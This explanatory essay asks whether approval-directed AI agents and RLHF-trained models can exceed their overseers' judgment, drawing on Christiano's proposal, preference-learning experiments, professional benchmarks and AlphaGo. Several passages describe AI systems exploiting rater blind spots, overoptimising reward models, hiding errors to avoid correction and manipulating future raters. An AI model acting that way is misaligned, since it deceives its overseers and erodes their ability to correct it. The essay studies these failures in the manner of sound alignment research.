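# Whether an approval-directed AI can exceed its overseer's judgment

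## Approval-directed agents and the limit set by their overseer

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that estimates how highly a particular person or group, its overseer, would rate each possible action after thinking it over, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. Its main appeal is safety, because a person who thinks an action over is unlikely to approve of a disastrous one. But the same reliance on the overseer's approval seems to prevent the agent from ever doing better than the overseer can judge, and Christiano said so in the original proposal.

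In that essay, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles), Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. The simplest version of Arthur contains a question-answering system that can put a probability on any sentence. For every action open to it, Arthur puts one question to that system: if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good this action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, what would he answer? Arthur goes through all the actions and takes the one with the highest expected answer. In symbols, the chosen action is

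$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

where $R$ is Hugh's rating and $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$ is the average of the ratings Arthur thinks possible for action $a$, each weighted by its probability. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, uses the same expression in a formal model of such agents. Hugh himself rates few actions or none. Nor does Arthur need a working copy of his brain: as Christiano told a reader in the discussion of *recent ai safety work*, the agent predicts approval in the way a goal-directed agent predicts consequences, without simulating the universe to do it.

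Because the formula takes an average, the way Hugh rates actions matters as well as what he knows. Christiano illustrates this with a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01. Arthur therefore drives, which is a terrible bet, even though Hugh knows everything relevant. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to give risky behaviour lower ratings, or to penalise needless caution only slightly. For instance, if waiting at a sound bridge earned 0.995, waiting would average just over 0.995 and Arthur would stay put.

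Arthur differs from two more familiar designs. A chess program that learns from outcome reward, a signal based on what happens after an action, comes to play whatever wins, even if no one can explain why the moves work. A program that learns from demonstrations, in this case games people have played, comes to play as those people do. It may avoid their random mistakes, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that it cannot otherwise go beyond its examples. Arthur needs only a prediction of how Hugh would rate the move, not a result or an example to copy. Oesterheld interprets Christiano as saying that the overseer must look only at the action and never at its outcome.

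Arthur also has its overseer, Hugh, rate one action at a time. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) contrasts this with an agent that plans ahead for overall approval. That agent has a reason to manipulate whoever will rate it later. For Arthur to act on a plan to manipulate Hugh, the plan would need a good rating from Hugh as he is now, before any manipulation, and he would strongly disapprove.

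Christiano wrote that the quality of decisions made by Arthur, the agent, cannot exceed the lesser of its own ability and that of Hugh, its overseer, because "Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh." In chess, for example, Arthur would ideally play good moves, but it actually plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh would reject a queen sacrifice that wins nine moves later, Arthur keeps the queen, even if its own calculation shows the win. Christiano adds that when Arthur can predict Hugh's answers exactly, it is in effect doing what Hugh instructs.

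Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, finds the limit most worrying in research. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase. A learned stand-in for today's supervisor cannot rate the plan, because that supervisor has no idea what the words mean.

### What counts as the overseer's judgment

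The formula uses Hugh's rating of a move, not the move he would have played. In chess, rating moves and playing well are closely related skills. A position offers only a few dozen legal moves, so anyone who could rate them all correctly could, given enough time, play well by picking the top one. Most work is different. Nobody writes a good novel by ranking the possible novels, but many people who could never write one can tell which of two is better. Christiano's chess example is therefore close to the least favourable case for an agent to outperform its overseer.

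Irving and colleagues describe the gap between what a person can demonstrate and what they can judge with an analogy from complexity theory. A computer can quickly find answers to problems in the class P. For problems in the class NP, it can quickly check a proposed answer, though finding one may be far harder. Similarly, a person can show a robot how to pick up a block but cannot show a robot with unfamiliar joints how to do a backflip, though they can see whether it has done one. Some behaviour is harder still, and a person cannot judge it even on seeing it, either because it is too hard to follow without help or because its flaw is too subtle.

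Take a client who has hired an architect to design a house. "The client's judgment" could mean at least four things.

The client's own performance is the house they could design alone. That design would probably be unfit to build, and an architect can quickly produce a better one.

The client can also judge a finished set of plans by what she notices in them herself, which is unaided evaluation. She sees that the kitchen faces north, that the stairs take up half the hall, and that the second scheme is better than the first. An architect who worked only for her approval at this level could give her a far better house than she could design, but she would not give the architect credit for a clever drainage scheme that she cannot appreciate, or object to an undersized beam that she does not notice.

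The overseer would notice the beam if she had a month to think, a scale model and an engineer's report. Assisted evaluation means what an overseer can recognise as good with tools, helpers or more time. Its limit isn't fixed, because it rises with the help available.

Finally, she may sign off the foundations without examining them because the architect's last forty houses are still standing. This is deference, which means approving an action because of who or what proposed it, without judging the action itself. In one sense deference removes the ceiling, because the foundations can now be as good as the architect is able to make them, though they can also be as bad. Christiano's rule gives an agent no guidance here, because if the client would approve any foundations the architect proposes, every option has the same expected rating. Good foundations then have to come from something else,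 such as the architect's training or what happened to the earlier houses. Deference is already part of official thinking about AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. People cannot approve every step of such tasks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability.

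The cases in the following sections fall into these levels. An AI can far exceed its overseer at one level but still be limited by the overseer at the next.

The minimum claim almost certainly refers to the hypothetical Hugh rather than the real one, judging by Christiano's answers to why Hugh would want Arthur if Arthur can do no better than he can. The simplest answer is that Arthur saves Hugh work. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while he relaxes. The other answers all involve better judgment than the real Hugh's. The hypothetical Hugh can think about a decision for longer than would ever be practical for the real one, and he can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge much smaller steps. For example, he might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore instead of its final move. If Arthur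 makes billions of such choices a second and each gets Hugh's full attention, Christiano expects the whole system to be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer for a more capable successor.

The essay that limits Arthur, the agent, to the ability of Hugh, its overseer, also predicts that Arthur will outclass Hugh. The two claims are compatible if the limit is what Hugh can evaluate with assistance, and Arthur outclasses only Hugh working alone. In a companion essay on Arbital about agents of this general kind, Christiano says that they "only have as much foresight as the user", then loosens the condition. The user's ability only has to be close to the AI's, and the user could take days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. The user may also hand the evaluation to other people he trusts, but he may not simply take the AI's word without an explanation.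 In Christiano's picture, if people cannot understand how an action serves their goals, the agent does not take it.

### What the limit is for

Christiano saw some benefit in this limit, arguing that an approval-directed agent should "fail gracefully" when its designer makes a mistake. If a designer gives a capable goal-directed machine a slightly wrong goal, the machine has a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would correct it. If the designer instead misspecifies Hugh, Arthur might work for the approval of a bored Hugh who barely glances at what he rates. Arthur would then do careless, superficial work rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and someone would soon notice, unless Hugh approved of actions that conceal the problem. Similarly, if Arthur turns out cleverer than anyone planned, some of its cleverness is wasted, because it cannot use excellent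 plans that Hugh would not appreciate. Christiano called this a serious problem, but one that people can fix by trial and error.

The companion essay adds that an agent needs only the vaguest idea of human beings to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Even a poor model of the user should lead the agent to ask what to do and to avoid manipulating anyone, and the user can then correct its other behaviour.

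Readers objected in the comments. By Christiano's account, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a system might learn a rule like "this person approves of whatever maximises expected utility", define utility wrongly, and do something irreversible as a result. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, and that the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice this. Ryan Carey's objection is harder to dismiss. Actions similar to what people ordinarily do may well be safe, but an agent that searches for the highest-rated action does not stay close to them, and may end up choosing a strange, extreme one that is rated highly but is catastrophic.

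Christiano's original essay concedes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. If Hugh has blind spots, meaning kinds of error he regularly misses or rewards, the minimum claim gives an upper bound on how good Arthur's decisions can be but no lower bound. Hugh playing his own chess would seldom stumble on the one losing move that looks brilliant to him, but an agent that searches every move for the one he would rate highest will find it if it exists. Extra cleverness in the agent is wasted without harm when Hugh's ratings are merely coarse, but when they are wrong in a consistent direction, it makes the agent better at finding actions he overrates. Christiano suggests making the steps of Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed too, since Hugh would not approve of a search for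 his own mistakes. The essay leaves open whether anyone can build such an agent, and ranks this as probably the most important question for later work.

People who supervise AI agents can become inattentive, like the bored Hugh. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue," in which an agent asks for permission so often that its users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The graceful-failure argument is little help here because it concerns an agent that aims only at the rating, so that a lazy rater gets lazy work. According to the same paper, developers of current agents largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy. The user's approval permits or blocks such an agent's actions, but something else has shaped the agent, so it does not do less when the user stops paying attention.

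### Training on human ratings

The closest relative of Arthur in wide use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three stages. Developers first train the model to copy demonstrations, answers that people have written. Next they show people pairs of the model's own answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, and they use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and stands in for them from then on. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and developers fit the scores so that

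$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and answers with equal scores should each have an even chance. In the last stage, the developers train the language model to maximize its answers' scores minus a penalty for drifting far from the model trained on demonstrations. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

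The reward model plays Hugh's role here, with a whole answer as the action, and Oesterheld intends approval-directed agency as a model of reinforcement learning in this sense. But Hugh deliberates for hours, perhaps with assistants, while a reward model predicts the judgments raters gave under the conditions in which they worked. One reason Liu and colleagues give for following demonstrations with comparisons is that people often find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. However, adding the same amount to every score leaves the reward model's predicted comparisons unchanged, so the scores rank answers without showing whether any of them is good. When a rater picks the less wrong of two wrong answers, its score rises just as if it had been right.

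## Summaries and answers rated above those people write

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips by watching short clips of its movements and choosing the ones they liked better. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg. The researchers never controlled its joints themselves, and they had no formula for scoring a backflip. They wanted a way to train machines on tasks where people can only "recognize" good behaviour, not necessarily demonstrate it (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, also proposed approval-directed agents.

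Hopper tried movements and adjusted them to raise its score from a reward model. Meanwhile, the program showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of these movements. The person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them, and the program kept updating the reward model to fit these choices. To save effort, the program trained several reward models at once and showed the person the pairs on which their predictions differed most. It also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people slip even when one clip is obviously better.

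After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. It had exceeded its overseers' own performance, since none of them had shown it a backflip or could easily have done so, but they could still judge the result unaided, because anyone who watches the clip can see whether the leg went round and landed. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by eye, so the evidence is informal, though informal evidence is nearly enough for a backflip.

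The same project suggests that the method works less well when clips are hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues also tried it on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the learner to come close to the results of ordinary training on the score. Atari games were harder. With human feedback, the learner never got past the first level of Qbert, and the researchers suspect that short clips of that game confuse people.

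### Why judging can be easier than doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that judging a result is often easier than producing it, partly because the judge can skip credit assignment, the work of finding which of many earlier actions caused the result. Someone demonstrating a backflip has to know when and how hard to push off, while a judge only has to see that the robot landed on its head. The learning algorithm then works out which movements to change. Leike and colleagues add that methods which require the user to supply nearly optimal behaviour don't usually lead to strongly superhuman performance, because the user has to solve credit assignment first.

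Comparing is also easier than scoring. Christiano and colleagues found that people answered much more consistently when they chose between two clips than when they gave a single clip a numerical score.

The advantage disappears on some tasks, and Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an example. Suppose a walker asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If she doesn't know, she cannot rate the answer "yes" any better than she could have answered the question herself, because choosing between the two answers is the whole task. Leike and colleagues think the advantage returns if she also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. She could look at the gills and the stem, for instance. Her evaluation is then assisted rather than unaided, and it depends on the explanation mentioning the features that matter.

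### Reddit summaries and answers from the web

Summarization is a good candidate for this kind of training because a rater can read the original and see what a summary leaves out. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add a short summary to their long posts. The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using these summaries as demonstrations and hiring raters to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. The published dataset has almost 65,000 comparisons.

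Raters chose between a model's summary and the one the poster had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a fairly small model trained on feedback. They preferred it 43% of the time when it came from a model ten times that size that had only copied demonstrations, which is about what one would expect of an imperfect copy. A larger model trained on feedback did better still, but it also wrote longer summaries, which raters can prefer because they have room for more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger model's share fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Raters also scored the summaries out of seven, and gave full marks to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the posters'.

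However, the AI outperformed Reddit users, not its overseers. The users presumably wrote their summaries in a hurry and without pay, and the raters wrote none. A careful rater with ten minutes might have written a better summary than either the users or the model. The experiment shows that training on raters' choices can make a model's summaries much better than the demonstrations it started from, which is a slightly weaker result than exceeding the raters' own performance.

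Stiennon and colleagues also worked to make their raters' choices worth learning from, because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought fairly poor. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so the researchers' own judgments were not a much more consistent standard for training.

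Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, set up a fairer comparison between the model and people. They gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser to search, follow links and save quotations, and had it write paragraph-long answers with references. People used the same browser to answer the same kind of question, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and supplied about 6,000 demonstrations for the model to copy. The researchers used about 21,500 comparisons between model answers to train and test a reward model.

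For each new question, the best version wrote 64 answers and picked the one that scored highest on that reward model, without further training on its scores. Raters preferred the chosen answer to one by a human demonstrator 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Nakano and colleagues would not have expected imitation alone to get past 50%. Raters also preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

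The chosen answers did even better, at 69%, against the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Nakano and colleagues trust that figure less, partly because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers. They removed the references from the model's answers to make the comparison fairer, but this left raters with no easy way to check facts, and the difference in style could still show which answer came from Reddit.

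WebGPT's references matter for deciding which human ability it exceeded. One question asked why societies treat certain words as bad, which few raters would know. But they could use the quotations to check whether an answer had support without doing their own research, which is a modest form of assisted evaluation. This works better for checking whether a source supports a claim than whether the source is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the same system gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 alone but worse than people. So in 2021 a model could write answers that raters preferred to a person's while being less reliable than a person on questions about common misconceptions.

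### Doctors and other professionals as judges

By 2025, AI models were competing with specialists. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote in advance what a good reply in each conversation should include or avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against these roughly 48,000 criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' about as often as physicians' matched each other's.

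OpenAI also had physicians write replies, some alone and others by trying to improve replies from OpenAI's models. The physicians working alone scored lowest. Those given answers from September 2024 models could improve them. But by April 2025, the newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the physicians, who could no longer improve on the models' answers.

A physician's failure to improve a model's answer is stronger evidence of the model's ability than a physician's writing a worse answer from scratch, because an editor can keep everything good in the draft and needs only to notice what is wrong. If the edited version scores no higher, either the physician saw nothing to fix or the criteria don't reward the fixes. The 2025 models therefore seem to have reached roughly the limit of what one physician, working alone on a draft, could add. They had not exceeded the judgment of the physicians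 as a group, and no model could under this scoring, because a reply gains nothing from an insight that none of the physicians included in the criteria.

The method probably favours AI in one respect, because a busy doctor's two-sentence reply may be sound and still lose points for what it leaves out, while a model loses nothing by being thorough. GPT-4.1 also graded its own replies as well as the others, and no patient acted on any of them. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes a successor test, built on tasks clinicians actually bring to a chatbot, in which at least three physicians settle each example.

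*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, including law, accounting, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, along with the spreadsheet, slide deck or other product they had made. Other experts in the same occupation then read each request and ranked the professional's product against an AI's, without labels showing which was which. In October 2025, they rated the work of the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and today's models are much stronger.

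Some later work with GDPval has replaced the experts with AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses a small Google model to compare each AI product with the professional's. In a check, that model and two other AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. This suggests that their judgments are fairly consistent, but the three models could share a bias that professionals don't have. Patwardhan and colleagues did test an automated grader against people, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

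GDPval also put a number on how much easier judging is than doing. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks used in the comparisons, and graders needed 109 minutes to judge an attempt at it. Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate what a professional gains by letting a model try once, checking the result, and doing the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough:

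$$T = t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{check}} + (1-w)\,t_{\text{self}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of attempts that are good enough. For OpenAI's GPT-5, $w$ was 39%, which gives an expected time of about 360 minutes and makes the professional 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 took less than five minutes. Most of the lost time savings come from checking the model's work and redoing the jobs it didn't do well enough. Even if every attempt were good enough, a professional who spent 109 minutes checking each one would work less than four times as fast as before. An AI can exceed its overseer's own performance by a wide margin and still save little time if the overseer evaluates each piece of work.

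### What "preferred" leaves out

A preference rate measures how often raters prefer one piece of work to another, but not by how much. If an AI's reports are slightly better than a professional's nine times out of ten and ruinous the tenth time, they have a preference rate of 90%.

Patwardhan and colleagues looked into this by asking other experts how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks it had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the person's. About 29% of the ratings were worse than that, including roughly 3% that the experts called catastrophic, meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. The preference rate counts all these cases as losses.

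The test's results also reflect appearance as well as substance. Black squares once appeared in more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 made. The researchers wrote a prompt, mostly about layout, that told the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The experts were right to object to the squares, because a report full of them isn't finished, but some of what separates winners from losers on this test is plainly not professional judgment. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

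Finally, a preference only ranks work against the alternatives it was compared with. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, instead judged models by the standard that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, expects of its staff. The models did tasks the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the leading models scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the employee standard.

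That is compatible with the GDPval results. GDPval's prompts contain everything needed for the job, whereas Epoch's tasks require the model to find the context itself. GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their length.

### Picking the best-rated of many

WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept one. A calculation shows how a search like this can find a better answer than the overseer could write, even when her ratings are quite poor. Suppose the true quality $q$ of a candidate answer follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overseer doesn't see $q$, and her rating is $r = q + \varepsilon$. The error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $q$ and has the same distribution, so half of the variation in her ratings is noise. Suppose the best answer she could write has quality 1.0, which is better than about 84% of the candidates.

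Because quality and noise vary equally, half of any rating above the average is real on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} = \frac{r}{2}$$

On average, the highest of 10 draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above. Her ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the top rating among 10 candidates averages about 2.18. That candidate's true quality averages 1.09, rising to 1.77 with 100 candidates and 2.29 with 1,000.

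The overseer's pick from ten candidates is slightly better than her own best effort, and her pick from a thousand is much better. This holds even though the typical candidate is much worse than what she would write and her ratings are half noise. Her poor judgment still lowers the result, because a perfect judge choosing from the same thousand candidates would get 3.24.

Now suppose that 1% of the candidates have a hidden flaw that the overseer finds attractive, such as an invented statistic that makes the answer sound authoritative. The flaw lowers true quality by 3 and raises her rating by 4. She uses the same search as before.

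| Candidates | True quality without the flaw | True quality with the flaw | How often the winner is flawed | Winner's average rating with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.76 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −0.15 | 46% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.62 | 94% | 6.2 |

With 100 candidates, the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random. With 1,000 it is much worse, and almost every chosen answer has the flaw. The overseer would see only the last column, which keeps improving. True quality peaks at an average of 0.77 with about a dozen candidates, so once the flaw exists, no number of candidates will beat, on average, the 1.0 answer she could have written herself.

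The average loss from the flaw grows with every extra candidate because she likes the flaw. If she merely failed to notice it, so that it lowered quality by 3 without changing her rating, flawed answers would win only as often as they appear, which is 1% of the time. The average loss would then stay at 0.03 however long the search.

### Searching too hard

Researchers call this effect overoptimisation, which means raising a score until the thing it was supposed to measure gets worse. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human raters in 2020. They trained a series of models to score highly on an early version of their reward model, optimising some more strongly than others, and asked people to compare the summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to the summaries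 that people liked less.

The reward model was at fault in that case, since the raters marked the bad summaries down as soon as they saw them. Christiano and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2017, when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Fresh comparisons fix errors like these because a person sees the strange behaviour and objects, but if the raters themselves are mistaken, they will repeat the mistake in the new comparisons.

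Human ratings are too expensive for mapping the whole rise and fall, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human. Its scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned to imitate it. Gao and colleagues then picked the answers that a small model scored highest and looked up what the large one thought of them. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the true score followed

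$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. The constant $\alpha$ gives the early benefit, and $\beta$ the damage that builds up as $d$ grows. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. At twice that distance the benefit is gone, and beyond it the search gives worse answers than picking at random. Gao and colleagues derived this curve from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Training by reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

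The curve resembles the second version of the worked example more than the first. Gao and colleagues point out that if a reward model's errors were only independent, bell-curve noise, the true score would always rise with the predicted one. The true score fell, so some of the errors must have been ones that a search can find and exploit.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between predicted and true scores was about the same. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that a more capable agent will automatically be better at exploiting its overseer. But both language models were small by today's standards, and they were answering ordinary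 prompts rather than planning.

Some newer training methods have no separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers, which seemed a likely cause, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

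How far a search can safely go depends on how much the overseer has judged. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\text{average gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. $K$ is how far the agent may move from the original model's answers, measured on the same scale as $d^2$. The reasoning is close to that of the worked example. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers. The overseer's choices give no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others gives average quality at best. The agent can therefore do no better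 than the best relevant answer that people have compared, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

The formula takes the lesser of the agent's effort and the overseer's, much as Christiano's claim about Arthur and Hugh takes the lesser of their abilities. But it depends on how many judgments the overseer supplies, and would be the same whether the rater was careful or careless. Searching harder helps until $K$ reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that, more search adds nothing in the idealised case and risks overoptimisation with a real reward model.

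Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large reward model in place of the human, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score reached with each model rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. The pattern also held when they made about a third of the comparisons wrong. Under either rule, returns diminish quickly. To double $\sqrt{\log M}$, an overseer who had made 600 comparisons would have to make about 130 billion.

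## Move 37 and the charge that approval is uncompetitive

On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. On move 37 AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a black stone diagonally next to a white one, on the fifth line from the right-hand edge. Players learn that a shoulder hit so far from the edge is too generous, because it usually lets the opponent build solid territory between the stone and the edge.

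Professional commentators at first thought Move 37 was a mistake, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, and Hassabis calls the move decisive. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced human would have played it. An Younggil, another professional, found the move intriguing but also admired Lee's reply, and thought the lead changed hands several times before AlphaGo won.

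DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million moves from recorded games. AlphaGo then played against versions of itself, and the training reinforced whatever led to wins. Based on the human games, AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would choose Move 37, but self-play had trained it to evaluate positions well enough to rate the move as strong anyway. Its reward depended only on who won, not by how much, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. This helps explain why several of its other moves looked slack to professionals.

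The one-in-ten-thousand figure describes how likely a person was to play the move, not how people would rate it once they saw it. The commentators' reaction is therefore better evidence that approval would have held AlphaGo back.

### What experts' ratings would have taught

Suppose DeepMind had instead trained AlphaGo on professionals' ratings of single moves, with each rating estimating the chance of winning. At first sight, the professionals rate a conventional move 0.6 and Move 37 only 0.3. An agent trained on these quick ratings would play the conventional move, no matter how far ahead it could calculate.

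Christiano's hypothetical overseer has hours to think, though, and that could change the result. Fan Hui was also puzzled at first, but he has said that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Suppose that after an afternoon's study there is a probability $p$ that the professionals would raise their rating of Move 37 to 0.7, and that otherwise they would leave it at 0.3. Its expected rating is then

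$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which exceeds 0.6 only if $p$ is above 0.75. The agent plays Move 37 if it is more than 75% confident that the experts would come round. The same professionals could therefore block the move at a glance and approve it after study.

Fan Hui's change of mind within ten seconds is weak evidence that others would come to approve of the move, because he had spent months advising DeepMind and knew that AlphaGo had chosen it. He may have assumed the move was right and only been working out why. He would probably have given the same shoulder hit less patient attention if an unknown amateur had played it.

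Rating moves also takes human time, while a computer can determine the result of a game by itself. Even 100,000 games of 200 moves contain 20 million moves. At one minute per move, a professional working 2,000 hours a year would need about 167 years to rate them. A reward model would reduce the work by learning from a sample, but it would probably also learn the experts' prejudice against high shoulder hits.

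An approval-directed agent could still have played Move 37 by proposing to play whatever AlphaGo recommended. A sensible overseer who knew about AlphaGo's 5–0 win against Fan Hui might well have approved. But this is deference to AlphaGo, and it works only because someone has already trained AlphaGo on wins.

Outcome reward leaves blind spots too. In the fourth game, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo began to play badly. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) counts this as his 78th move of the match. DeepMind's researchers looked for a bug and found none. Lee had found a move that AlphaGo could not handle, though AlphaGo won the match 4–1. A blind spot like this makes AlphaGo lose games, so more training against opponents who exploit it can correct it. But an agent trained on raters' approval gets no less reward for sharing their blind spots.

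Professionals soon began to copy AlphaGo's unusual openings in tournaments, although Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that no one fully understood why some of them worked. The copied moves had not yet brought clearly better results, perhaps because people didn't know how to follow them up. Deferring to a program on a move is of limited use to a player who must choose the following moves without it.

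### Judging before and after the result

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, generalize from cases like this. They object to training on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. They write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters underappreciate.

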